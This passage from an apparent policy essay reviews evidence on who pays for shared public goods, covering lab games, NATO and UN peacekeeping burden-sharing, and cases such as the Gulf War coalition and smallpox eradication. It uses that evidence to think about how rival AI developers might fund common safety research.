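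Confusion could produce a similar pattern. When the best choice is to contribute everything, any mistake is a contribution that is too low and looks like spite, whereas any mistake looks like kindness when the best choice is to contribute nothing. Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2004), in *How Universal is Behavior?*, ran both types of game in four countries and found only minor differences between countries. Their data did not fit the idea that people contribute only out of confusion, and they needed a cooperative motive to explain what people did. Some players may still have acted out of spite, but the results count against treating the wish to be ahead as the usual motive, or as a feature of one national culture.

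Spite can increase contributions. In a two-player game by Cason, Saijo and Yamato, described in *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, each player could first commit to paying nothing, and anyone who hadn't committed then chose how much to pay. Fewer people committed to paying nothing as the game went on, which Cason and colleagues attributed to spite rather than kindness. This probably happened because players facing a declared free-rider paid less than would have been best for themselves, which made free-riding less rewarding. The large developer in the earlier example also paid less as its r rose, but the small developer had nothing to gain by paying more, so the cut only shrank the programme.

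International relations scholars have tested the same motive with choices closer to their own subject. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that how much people weighed relative gains depended on their beliefs, their opponent and the situation. Some preferred an equal split to getting ahead. Others looked at relative gains when there was something to win, but at absolute gains when there was something to lose.

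The mixed rule matters for AI because one programme can be described either way. Shared research on deception in models could be "a better product for all members" or "a smaller chance of an accident that hurts all members". If executives think like the subjects who followed this rule, the second description would provoke less rivalry. Wording alone probably won't have much effect, since a competitor's engineers will work out the research's commercial value. The rest of the evidence gives stronger support to Rousseau's broader finding, which fits Grieco's view that sensitivity to a rival's gains depends on who the rival is. That finding is another reason not to use one fixed r for every programme.

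### From students to states and companies

Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average for about two hours, and Milinski's players had €40 at stake. With sums that small, people can afford to be generous or to act on a grudge. Fehr and Gächter found that free-riding made cooperators angry, and thought this anger made the threat of punishment credible. A developer deciding whether to pay $5 million has more reason to calculate, and its directors can overrule an angry chief executive. The games can't show whether a company would punish a free-rider less readily than a student would, or more effectively because it expects to deal with the same rivals for years.

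The players were also acting for themselves, while a diplomat or a company's policy chief acts for others. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, studied this difference with a version of the collective-risk game. A conference abstract by Milinski (2015), *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, describes 18 players in six "countries" of three, playing three games of ten rounds. In one treatment, each country's representative decided for all three members and could be voted out after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives. These representatives steadily paid less than their share, and the fairer players made up nearly all of the shortfall to avoid the loss. Everyone gained, and the selfish representatives' countries gained most.

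So individual players may be more generous than their delegates would be. A negotiator who pays less than the others looks successful at home, at least if the target is met. This seems at least as true of a company, whose shareholders are unlikely to reward it for being fair to its competitors.

The games also differ from AI safety funding in other ways. Developers can stay out of a fund, but the players couldn't decline to take part. Nobody can tell developers what a year of interpretability research will return, whereas players in the ordinary public goods game knew exactly what a contribution would return. Developers' revenues also differ enormously, while most players started with equal means. For these reasons, laboratory contribution levels, such as the opening 40% to 60%, are poor forecasts of how much of its safety budget a company would share.

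Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because the researchers changed one rule and kept the rest the same. Fehr and Gächter's students played both with and without punishment, so the rule explains the difference. An organiser therefore has reason to try a visible penalty, a known target or a chance to talk, but should be cautious about predicting how much it will help. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast how groups would do with punishment in 20 new versions of the game. The academics' average forecast was barely more accurate than guessing the same figure every time, and no more accurate than the laypeople's.

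## Statistical studies of who pays in NATO and UN peacekeeping

Military budgets involve far larger sums than laboratory games, and the people who set them act for whole countries. If the exploitation hypothesis is right, the largest members of an alliance should spend a larger share of their national income on defense than the small ones do.

### NATO in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income, and by the percentage of GNP each spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7%. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

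The correlation between an ally's size and its burden was 0.49. If the two were unrelated, a correlation that high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For 1960, it was 0.64. The larger allies also tended to have higher incomes per person, but this didn't explain the result, because allies with richer populations did not spend a larger share on defence.

Portugal was the main exception, ranking thirteenth in GNP but second in burden, at 7.7%, partly because of its war in Angola. Turkey ranked tenth in GNP and fifth in burden. The correlation is 0.73 without Portugal and 0.91 if Greece and Turkey are also left out, but after seeing the results, dropping the countries that don't fit would make almost any theory look better. If only the United States is dropped, the correlation falls to 0.36, which is not significant with 13 countries. The results of a study of a handful of AI developers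 would depend just as heavily on one or two of them.

A second comparison is more persuasive because it involves the same countries in the same year. NATO members each paid for their own armies but split the cost of common pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages. In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Relative to income, Norway paid about seven times as much towards infrastructure as the United States. The rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on infrastructure was −0.54, so members with larger economies tended to contribute a smaller share of their income, the reverse of the usual pattern.

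Olson and Zeckhauser attributed small allies' generous payments for NATO infrastructure mainly to the percentage cost shares. An ally that pays only 2% of the cost of each additional pipeline has less reason to stop early than one that pays the full cost. However, the pipelines and depots were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which were mostly small. The total bill was also low enough that a small country could gain some prestige by paying generously. The effect of these benefits can't be separated from that of the formula using the available data.

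### The pattern after 1966

Later researchers repeated the test, usually with gross domestic product (GDP) in place of GNP. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) lists the earlier results. Sandler and Forbes found a significant correlation in every year from 1960 to 1966, but only in 1973 from 1967 to 1975. Khanna and Sandler found none after 1966 in data through 1992. Sandler and Shimizu extended the series through NATO's expansion into eastern Europe in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*.

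| Year | Allies counted | Correlation of size and burden | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 14 | 0.64 | Olson and Zeckhauser |
| 1964 | 14 | 0.49 | Olson and Zeckhauser |
| 1988 | 15 | 0.31 | Sandler and Murdoch |
| 1996 | 15 | 0.05 | Sandler and Murdoch |
| 1999 | 18 | 0.14 | Sandler and Shimizu |
| 2009 | 27 | −0.02 | Sandler and Shimizu |
| 2010 | 27 | 0.27 | Sandler and Shimizu |

None of the figures from 1988 onwards is statistically significant. But with so few countries, the test could easily miss a real but moderate relationship, and even a fall from 0.49 to 0.05 between two single years might be chance. The decline is believable mainly because it lasted for decades and several researchers found it with different statistics, although they used much the same data.

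Sandler and Murdoch explain the decline by a change in military doctrine. NATO at first relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected every ally at once and cost the smaller ones nothing. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", planning to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces and escalate only if necessary. An army on an ally's own border protects that ally more than it protects distant ones, and an ally with a weak army might invite an attack. Small countries therefore gained more joint products from their defence spending.

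Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, accepts that the correlation faded but gives two other reasons. Greece, Turkey and Portugal spent more for purely national aims, such as the rivalry between Greece and Turkey. The other European allies also cooperated more closely with each other. Oneal attributes this cooperation to Europe's growing interdependence in general, because military cooperation had not given the Europeans a credible defence of their own. He concludes that NATO still produced a fairly pure public good.

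The timing only partly supports the doctrine as the explanation. According to Sandler and Murdoch, the political scientist Bruce Russett found that the correlation had already begun to fall sharply in 1961, six years before flexible response. Both accounts also predict the same weaker correlation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If private benefits kept small allies paying, the organiser of a common safety programme should offer some. If wider cooperation kept them paying, developers that already work together on other things may be more likely to contribute.

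Sandler and Murdoch predicted that the old pattern would return. NATO was taking on peacekeeping in places such as Bosnia, which benefits every country in the region, and only its largest members were investing heavily in ships and aircraft to move troops over long distances. For ten years the simple correlation gave this prediction little support. The correlation rose in 2010, after several poorer allies had cut their defence budgets (Latvia's fell from 2.63% of GDP to 1.15% in one year). When Sandler and Shimizu held income per person constant, the 2010 correlation was 0.36, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

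Meanwhile, the American share of NATO's military spending rose from 55.5% in 1999 to 70.4% in 2010. This is compatible with a correlation near zero because a rank correlation gives every country the same weight. Germany, Italy and Canada had large economies and spent small shares of them on their militaries, Greece and Turkey had smaller economies and spent larger shares, and the United States was only one country out of 27. The test measures whether burden generally rises with size, so it can't show whether one very large member is paying for nearly everything. In a bigger group, it would be hard to detect a large developer that paid the whole bill, as in the earlier example.

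### Whether payments match benefits

Sandler and Murdoch also asked whether each ally paid in proportion to the benefit it received. They estimated an ally's share of the benefit by averaging its shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders, meaning coastlines and borders with non-members. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47% of NATO's military spending and received an estimated 1.54% of the benefits, while France paid 8.45% and received an estimated 6.39%. Across all the allies, they found no systematic gap between shares of spending and shares of benefits in any year of the 1990s.

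Sandler and Shimizu found that allies' shares of NATO's costs stopped matching their shares of the benefits after 2002. They blamed the war on terror, the admission of new members and the widening gap in military technology. By 2010 only the United States and Britain were bearing a larger share of the costs than their estimated share of the benefits. One of the benefit measures included each ally's share of international terrorist attacks, since NATO was by then fighting in Afghanistan.

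There is good reason to doubt these benefit shares. By this measure, Canada received 17% of NATO's benefits in 1999 and paid 2% of the cost, largely because it has an enormous coastline, much of it in the Arctic. The three or four components are weighted equally because, as Sandler and Shimizu acknowledge, nobody knows the right weights. The test is also insensitive to the size of outliers. In 1999 the United States paid 55.5% of the cost for 25.7% of the estimated benefit, yet the test still found a match between costs and benefits, because it ranks the 18 gaps by size and a huge gap counts only as the largest.

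Developers would face a similar problem if they tried to pay for a common safety programme in proportion to how much each one benefits. Revenue, number of users and computing power are plausible measures of what a developer has at stake, and each developer would presumably prefer the measure that makes it look smallest.

### What counts as a contribution

Defence spending as a share of GDP is a convenient measure, but it includes much that has little to do with the alliance, such as spending on British forces in the Falklands and American forces in the Pacific. Oneal reports that NATO members have generally agreed to count all of a country's forces, wherever they are, because deterrence anywhere indirectly helps Europe. He also cites the economist Klaus Knorr, who criticised the measure at length but still called it the "least unsatisfactory" available. Conscription also distorts the measure,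 since a conscript costs the budget less than a volunteer doing the same job, so Oneal added 10% to the budgets of countries with a draft.

The most serious problem with comparing spending levels is that a country may spend more because it wants more defence, whether or not its allies are free-riding. The United States has interests in Asia and the Middle East that Denmark doesn't share, so its burden would probably be higher even if NATO had never existed. In *Free-riding in alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) argue that earlier tests therefore can't identify free-riding, and they look at the growth of spending instead of its level. If the United States raises its budget while the threat stays the same, an ally that responds by letting its own budget grow more slowly is behaving like a free-rider, however much it was spending before.

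This objection applies to most complaints about allies. Cato Institute (2023), a think tank that wants the United States to reduce its commitments abroad, reports that American allies accounted for about 36% of the world's output in 2022 but only 24% of its military spending. The allies therefore spend less relative to their means, but these figures don't show how much the United States would save without them, because it keeps some of its forces for its own purposes.

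Some European governments have replied that they pay in other ways, such as through foreign aid and UN peacekeeping. Hartley and Sandler (1999), in *NATO Burden-Sharing*, review a range of measures of such contributions. Averaging an ally's ranks on these measures can mislead, because defence costs so much more than peacekeeping that an ally ranked first in peacekeeping and last in defence has not paid an average share. Sandler and Murdoch therefore added up spending on defence, peacekeeping and aid, and divided the total by GDP. This hardly changed the correlations in data for 1994 to 1997. Sandler and Shimizu used a similar measure and, after controlling for other influences on spending, found that richer allies bore a disproportionate burden from 2004 onwards.

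Defence spending is also a poor measure of who takes the risks. Denmark spent about 1.4% of GDP on defence in the late 2000s, so it looks like a free-rider by that measure, but it lost about as many soldiers in Afghanistan per head of population as the United States did. In 2011 Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, complained of a two-tiered alliance in which only some members fight.

A developer's total safety budget, like a state's defence budget, would be an ambiguous measure of its contribution to shared work. It includes work that helps sell the developer's own products, and some of the other work remains unpublished. Payments into a common fund are easier to count, but counting only those would miss a developer that publishes a useful method at its own expense.

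### Alliances other than NATO

NATO has a superpower, a permanent staff and a nuclear arsenal, so it may be a poor guide to alliances in general. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, compared changes in members' military spending with their shares of total alliance GDP across 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. He found little evidence that members with a small share free-ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group he worked in, suggests that alliance security may not be much of a public good, or that members bargain over who pays.

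Thies (1987), in *Alliances and Collective Goods*, looked at seven alliances from before 1945 and also found burden-sharing that the theory could not adequately explain. He thought the theory needed to allow for how easily one ally's forces can replace another's, and for the difference between deterring a war and fighting one. For example, an ally's missiles can deter an attack on a country that has no army, but they can't hold its mountain passes if war breaks out.

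Small allies may still cut their budgets when they have good reason to trust their protectors. Statecraft Lab's *Alliance Participation, Treaty Depth, and Military Spending* (2021) introduces a separate study in which Alley distinguishes deep alliances, whose treaties commit members to close military cooperation, from shallow ones. Junior members of deep alliances usually spend less on defence because the promise of protection is more credible, while countries that join shallow ones often spend more. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* reports that earlier research has found that alliances raise spending, lower it or make no difference. One reason could be that studies mix the two types of alliance, whose effects may cancel out.

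Countries also sign narrower agreements on training, arms sales or intelligence. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that a country's defence spending rises as it signs more of them. Each partner can easily see whether the other is doing its part, and can quietly punish it if not. But when a country's partners also have agreements with each other, the denser network can encourage free-riding. Funding research in pairs might therefore make it easier for five developers to hold each other to their promises than paying into one fund would, but it might also duplicate work.

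Outside NATO, the claim that small members let large ones pay does not hold up well as a general rule. It may still apply where the theory's assumptions hold. An AI safety fund that publishes all its work resembles NATO's nuclear umbrella in 1960 more than a typical alliance, because in both cases the largest payer protects the others whether or not they pay.

### What made NATO's members spend more

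American presidents have complained about allied spending for most of NATO's history. In 1959 Eisenhower said that the Europeans were close to "making a sucker out of Uncle Sam", as the Cato Institute recounts. Most European defence budgets still shrank as a share of GDP after the Cold War. Lanoszka notes in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that in 2014 most European members spent less than 2% of GDP on defence, while the United States spent about 4%.

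That year the allies pledged to move towards 2% within a decade. Eleven met the guideline in 2023, and in August 2025 NATO estimated that all would meet it that year. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies agreed on a new target of 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as infrastructure and protecting networks.

The threat from Russia, rather than the 2014 pledge, may explain why NATO members raised their defence spending. Russia had seized Crimea a few months before the pledge, and it launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The differences in spending between members also fit the threat well. In NATO's 2025 estimates, Poland spent about 4.5% of GDP on defence and Lithuania about 4%, both well above the American 3.2%. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this by counting a country on the enemy's border as "large".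 Spain, at the other end of the continent, objected to the 5% target and said it could do what NATO required for about 2.1%.

The target seems to have mattered to the countries with less to fear. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Portugal and Spain all spent almost exactly 2% of GDP in the same estimates. Five countries with different geography and politics would be unlikely to choose the same figure if they were responding only to Russia. They may also have been responding to Donald Trump, who had suggested that the United States might not defend allies that didn't pay. Earlier presidents had mostly complained without threatening to withhold protection, a threat Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large ally could not credibly make.

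These causes cannot be cleanly separated because the threat, the target and American pressure all grew at about the same time. The figures suggest at most that danger explains which members spend the most, while a public target backed by some pressure explains where reluctant members stop raising their spending. A target can also raise reported spending more than it improves defence. Finance ministries could count many roads and bridges they already planned to build towards the 1.5% for related purposes, and AI developers could similarly relabel existing work to meet a safety target unless it defined safety work narrowly.

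### UN peacekeeping: assessed money and volunteered troops

Every member of the United Nations owes an assessed contribution to peacekeeping, set by a formula based on ability to pay. Poorer countries get discounts, and the five permanent members of the Security Council make up the difference. For 2025, the United States owed about 26% of the cost and China about 24%.

UN members don't always pay their assessments in full. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that larger countries would pay a larger fraction of theirs. Among 97 members in 1961, the rank correlation between GNP and the fraction of the normal assessment paid was 0.40. Chance would produce a correlation that strong less than 1% of the time. The figures covered all contributions to the UN, not just peacekeeping. In the same period, the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for operations they opposed, which no theory based on size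 would predict.

The United States pays the most for UN peacekeeping and now also owes the most. Since the 1990s, US law has capped its payments at 25% of the total, though Congress has sometimes lifted the cap. In October 2025, UN officials put US peacekeeping arrears at more than $2.8 billion and said they would have to send home about a quarter of the UN's peacekeepers. The UN has little leverage in such cases. A member that falls two years behind can lose its General Assembly vote, but a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto.

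UN peacekeeping troops come from a different group of countries than the money does. No formula obliges a country to send soldiers, and in recent years Nepal, Rwanda, Bangladesh and India have sent the most, while the United States has sent almost none. The UN pays governments a flat rate of more than $1,400 a month for each soldier, whatever the soldier earns at home. For a country with low military wages, this can cover much of a soldier's cost or even exceed it. The country's army also gains experience, and its government gains some standing abroad. Poor countries probably volunteer more for these private benefits than out of a special commitment to world peace. An AI testing body could copy the arrangement by charging rich developers and paying smaller ones to lend it engineers.

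When members fall behind on their peacekeeping assessments, the UN delays its payments to the governments that supplied the troops, so Nepal and Bangladesh in effect lend money to far richer countries.

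## Coalitions and joint programmes in which rivals paid

NATO's members are allies, and UN members have signed a charter that obliges them to pay. Rival AI developers have no such ties. Some programmes are a closer match because the governments involved had little trust in each other or a real choice about joining. Five examples are the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy in 1935, the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the naval patrols against Somali pirates, American payments to secure Soviet weapons, and the eradication of smallpox. The sanctions failed. The other four did most of what their organisers wanted, although Russia eventually withdrew from the weapons programme.

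### Sanctions on Italy, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. Eight days later the League ruled against Italy by fifty votes to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. From 18 November its members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, imports of Italian goods, and some exports to Italy.

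The members hoped to provide deterrence as a public good. If Italy suffered for this invasion, the next aggressor might hesitate, and small states everywhere would be safer. Members paid by giving up trade, so each one's cost depended on how much it had traded with Italy. Yugoslavia lost one of its best customers, while Canada lost very little.

Under the League's mutual assistance scheme, members would help those that the sanctions hurt most. *Application of Sanctions*, a press report from Geneva dated 30 October, counted 32 countries supporting the ban on loans, 29 supporting the trade bans and only 12 supporting mutual assistance. This suggests that many states were more willing to bear their own losses than to share those of others, though the count was early and may only show which measures governments could accept quickly.

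The bans left out oil, coal and iron, as EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* notes. Baer (2009), in *Sanctions and Security*, reports that League members still gave the limited sanctions a fair prospect of success. Ristuccia (2006), in *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy*, used Italian industrial data to work out what stronger sanctions would have done. The study found that Italian industry would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal, but that Italy was vulnerable to a sufficiently broad oil embargo.

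Germany had left the League, and the United States, the world's largest oil producer, had never joined. A member that stopped selling oil to Italy might have lost those sales to an American company. France also feared losing Italy as a partner against Germany. In February 1936 the New Zealand Herald's *Oil Sanctions* (1936) predicted that France would stop opposing an oil embargo, and remarked that it would lose little by agreeing because it produced and shipped little oil. But France continued to resist, German troops entered the Rhineland in March, Italy won its war in May, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

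Britain and the Soviet Union both applied the sanctions despite their rivalry, but a rival outside the group did the damage. Snidal argues that rivalry matters less among many states, but that didn't help here because the partners expected to lose trade and an ally to countries that hadn't joined. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would have the same weakness if one capable developer stayed out. A research fund is less vulnerable to outsiders because developers don't lose customers by paying into it.

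### The Gulf War coalition, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and five days later the American president ordered troops to the Gulf. The coalition that formed around them restored Kuwait's independence and stopped Iraq from controlling much of the region's oil. This benefited every oil importer, including those that did not help.

American officials twice asked other governments to help pay for the Gulf War, according to GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The first appeal, in August and September 1990, produced pledges of $9.7 billion from six governments. The second, in early 1991, produced another $44.8 billion. By April 1992, foreign governments had paid $53.7 billion of the $53.9 billion they owed after some corrections to the pledges. Saudi Arabia paid $16.8 billion, Kuwait $16.1 billion, Japan $10.0 billion, Germany $6.5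 billion, the United Arab Emirates $4.1 billion and South Korea $0.25 billion. All the other donors together gave the United States $29 million.

The share of the war's cost that foreign contributions covered depends on which costs are counted. MEES's *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn* (1992) reported a Defense Department figure of $7.3 billion left for the United States to pay, which would put the foreign share at 88%. That calculation included only the extra costs of the war. GAO estimated the total at more than $100 billion once it included raising, equipping and maintaining the 540,000 American troops, which brings the foreign share down to about half. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting a Price Tag on War Proves to Be a Battle* mentioned estimates under which the United States would make a profit. The foreign contributions were also hard to price. About 70% of the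 $5.6 billion in goods and services received by September 1991 was based on American estimates of what fuel, water and transport would have cost.

The pledges caused arguments. American officials believed Japan had promised $9 billion to the United States, while Japan said it had promised the money to the whole coalition. The yen then fell, which reduced the dollar value of the pledge. Japan sent another $500 million after the fighting, and the United States received $8.3 billion of the disputed sum. Members of an international safety fund could have the same quarrel if their pledges don't specify a recipient and a currency.

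*Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, 1994) used the coalition to test competing explanations of why states contribute to alliances: relative size, perceived threat, dependence on other members, and domestic institutions. Japan's contribution came closest to distinguishing between them. Japan depended on the United States for its defence, and it paid heavily. Theories based on size and on threat both pointed to a small contribution, presumably because the United States was acting anyway and Iraq was far away.

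They did not call this a decisive test. Japan was so dependent that a refusal to pay would have counted heavily against the theory, but its payment supported the theory less than passing a harder test would have. A decisive test would have needed a country that depended only slightly on an ally but paid anyway, when every other theory predicted it would not. They found no such case in the coalition.

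Dependence also explains the early negotiations better than enthusiasm does. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, Japan first offered $1 billion and doubled it after sharp criticism. A senior German official said that because the deployment was mainly American, "it should be paid for by one nation". Both governments later paid several times what they were first willing to offer. Their constitutions and public opinion made it hard for either to send troops instead.

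Few of the main payers were rivals of the United States. Syria, a longstanding adversary, sent soldiers, and the Soviet Union voted for the use of force at the UN but didn't join the fighting. The clearest sign of concern about a partner's gain came from France, a US ally. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger cite an official who suggested that some there worried that American success would "leave no room for us to operate there". France sent more troops. It could not have stopped the operation by staying out, so a fear of falling behind gave it a reason to take part.

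The coalition also did more than the League had done for countries that lost trade. Donors pledged about $16.1 billion in economic aid to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and others hurt by the embargo on Iraq, according to GAO. The United States separately forgave about $7 billion of Egyptian military debt. These payments removed an obvious reason to break the embargo. But the coalition also had a huge army, so they don't prove that compensation was decisive.

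### Patrols against Somali pirates

A warship that drives pirates away protects merchant ships of every nationality. More than 20,000 ships a year passed through the Gulf of Aden in the late 2000s, according to Outlook India's *Pirates and Protectors*. The Carter Center reports that Somali pirates hijacked 49 ships and took more than 1,000 hostages in 2010.

The European Union, NATO and a US-led task force each ran an operation, and China, Russia, India, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea and others patrolled independently. Under Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, the US Navy would have done most of the patrolling while everyone else relied on it. With no common budget, each government paid for its own ships, and shipowners paid for precautions such as armed guards.

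The navies also managed without a shared command. An officer who served as NATO's liaison to the task force writes in War on the Rocks that the three coalitions exchanged liaison officers and held weekly video conferences, and that Indian, Russian and Chinese ships and aircraft occasionally reinforced them. Navies can tell each other where their ships will be without revealing how their radar works.

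Attacks fell to 10 in 2012, and pirates hijacked only two ships between 2013 and 2023, according to The Conversation's *Somali piracy, once an unsolvable security threat, has almost completely stopped*. The article credits a combination of measures, including the patrols, the guards and better legal arrangements. Nobody knows how much the patrols would have achieved alone, so it is unclear how much a country gave up by free-riding on them.

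According to Jotup's summary of the article, France led the military action, and the United States later led on strategy and created a contact group to coordinate it. China and Russia supported the strategy because pirates had attacked their ships too. Several countries also wanted more than safe passage. Outlook India expected the most lasting effect of the piracy to be the opportunity it gave the navies of India, China and the European Union to operate far from home. *Piracy as a Security Challenge* says that Japan's patrols helped its government answer accusations of free-riding and loosen the limits on its armed forces. China kept patrolling for years after attacks had become rare, which is hard to explain by piracy alone.

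India, and probably the United States, did not welcome the experience China's navy gained. But keeping their own ships in port would not have prevented it, and would have left China with more of the ocean to itself. Rivalry probably increased the number of warships off Somalia. It might also lead more developers to join an AI testing body that writes standards, if each fears that staying out would leave the drafting to competitors.

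### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Congress passed an act drafted by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the act's main insight was that countries can improve their security together. The United States paid to dismantle missiles, protect nuclear material and destroy chemical weapons in a country that had aimed missiles at it for decades.

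The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme began as an emergency response run by the Defense Department. It later expanded to include the State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and the four together sought nearly $1.67 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Russia also paid. The programme covered about a third of the construction cost, or roughly $1 billion, of a plant near Shchuchye in the Ural region built to destroy some 5,500 tons of chemical agents, according to Wikipedia's *Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

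In the decade before 2002, the United States paid most of the foreign share of the cost of securing Russia's nuclear weapons, although a stolen weapon could have exploded in London or Tokyo. At the 2002 G8 summit, the G7 countries agreed to raise $20 billion over ten years. NTI's *10 Plus 10 Over 10 Program* describes the division: $10 billion from the United States and $10 billion from the other six combined. The United States then produced a little under half of the G7's combined GDP, so the split was close to proportional. On paper, the matching formula avoided the unequal burdens that Olson and Zeckhauser predicted. But it did not count what the United States had already paid, and the figures were pledges rather than payments.

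Concern that the programme was helping a rival persisted throughout. Dvorkin (2015) recalls in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* that the Senate and successive administrations changed their views of it many times. Critics complained that American money let Russia spend more on modernising its arsenal. This is crowding out on the recipient's side. If Russia would have spent $100 million guarding a site anyway, an American payment for the work leaves the site no safer and gives Russia $100 million more for missiles. But the payment buys security and frees no Russian money if Russia would have left the site unguarded. That was more plausible in the early 1990s, when Russia was struggling to pay its soldiers, than after oil revenues recovered.

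Russia also worried, because inspectors and contractors had to enter secret sites to confirm that the work had been done. The Congressional Research Service lists Russia's willingness to grant this access among the main disputes.

In 2012 Russia said it would not extend the original agreement. Russia and the United States signed a replacement in 2013, but in November 2014 Russia refused to approve any new nuclear security projects for 2015. That December, Russian officials said that the state nuclear company Rosatom would no longer accept American help with security upgrades at several sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015).

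Russia's seizure of Crimea earlier in 2014 and the sanctions that followed explain the timing better than they explain the decline, because joint projects had been winding down for some time and Russia had refused to extend the agreement two years earlier. Russia Matters points out that Russian nuclear security had improved considerably and that the old donor-recipient relationship needed to become one of equals. It still considers both countries less secure without the cooperation.

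The country receiving the money ended the programme. A developer that offers to pay for a weaker rival's security could face the same difficulty, since the rival would have to admit that it needs help and then let outsiders in. The Arms Control Association expected any future cooperation with Russia to involve fewer projects, shorter timelines and a narrower focus. The shorter timelines fit Fearon's argument that short agreements are easier to reach, but the programme would be much smaller.

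### Eradicating smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly that a united effort could eradicate smallpox within a decade. He also persuaded his government to donate 25 million doses of vaccine, according to the Future of Life Institute. A year later the disease was still endemic in 59 countries with about 60% of the world's population.

The smallpox eradication campaign started slowly. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, the World Health Organization (WHO) expected national governments to provide most of the money and staff, and relied on donated vaccine. The WHO was also busy with malaria. The campaign revived after 1965, when the United States pledged more support and the WHO set up a dedicated unit. It cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. International donors gave $98 million in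 total and the countries with the disease spent $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development. The Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine, and the United States provided much of the donors' money.

Poorer countries therefore paid about two thirds of the bill, the reverse of what the exploitation hypothesis predicts. They also had the most to gain directly, because their people were dying of the disease. Rich countries had mostly eliminated it and gained mainly by no longer having to vaccinate.

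That gain was still large enough that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days. Even if it had given only a tenth of the donors' $98 million, it could have paid the full amount alone and recovered it in 260 days. A beneficiary that large should have been willing to pay for everyone, like the large developer in the earlier example.

Money for smallpox eradication was hard to find. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) estimates that the global benefit was more than 400 times the cost, but concludes that success was not inevitable. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, he argues that each rich country expected another to pay and that no strong lobby was campaigning for eradication. The lack of a lobby matters for AI safety too, because a developer's chief executive may accept that shared research is worth far more than it costs and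 still leave the budget to a department with no particular interest in it.

Eradication is a weakest-link good, because one country with smallpox can reinfect all the others. By 1973 only five countries still had the disease, and the campaign concentrated on them. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

The Cold War kept the superpowers from working together in the early years and then became a major driver of the campaign to eradicate smallpox, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. They were competing for influence in the countries where smallpox was killing people, so giving vaccine also won goodwill. CSIS adds that the WHO acted as a go-between and that health experts could work fairly independently of politics. Both superpowers also learned from their efforts against smallpox and malaria that they could not isolate themselves from the rest of the world, according to the Science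 History Institute's *Political Ills*.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union seems to have resisted smallpox eradication because the other would gain. Perhaps the United States should have worried more, because the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, which would become more dangerous once people stopped vaccinating. Even a programme that looks equally good for everyone can give an advantage to a member that prepares to exploit it.

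### Why they paid

| Case | Who paid | Who could stay out | Rivals involved | Effect of fearing a rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring aggression, 1935–36 | League members, through lost trade | Any state; Germany and the United States were outside | Britain and the Soviet Union | Weakened the sanctions, mainly through fear of losing Italy to Germany |
| Freeing Kuwait, 1990–91 | Six governments paid nearly all of $53.7 billion; the United States supplied most of the troops | Distant oil importers | Syria and the United States | Gave France a reason to join |
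| Safe shipping off Somalia, from 2008 | Each navy for itself; shipowners for guards | Any shipping nation | The United States, China, Russia and India | Probably added ships |
| Securing Soviet weapons, from 1991 | The United States, later the rest of the G7, and Russia | Other G7 members; Russia could refuse help | The United States and Russia | Caused repeated disputes over money and access |
| Eradicating smallpox, 1958–1979 | Affected countries $200 million, donors $98 million | Rich countries without the disease | The United States and the Soviet Union | Little visible; competition for influence raised contributions |

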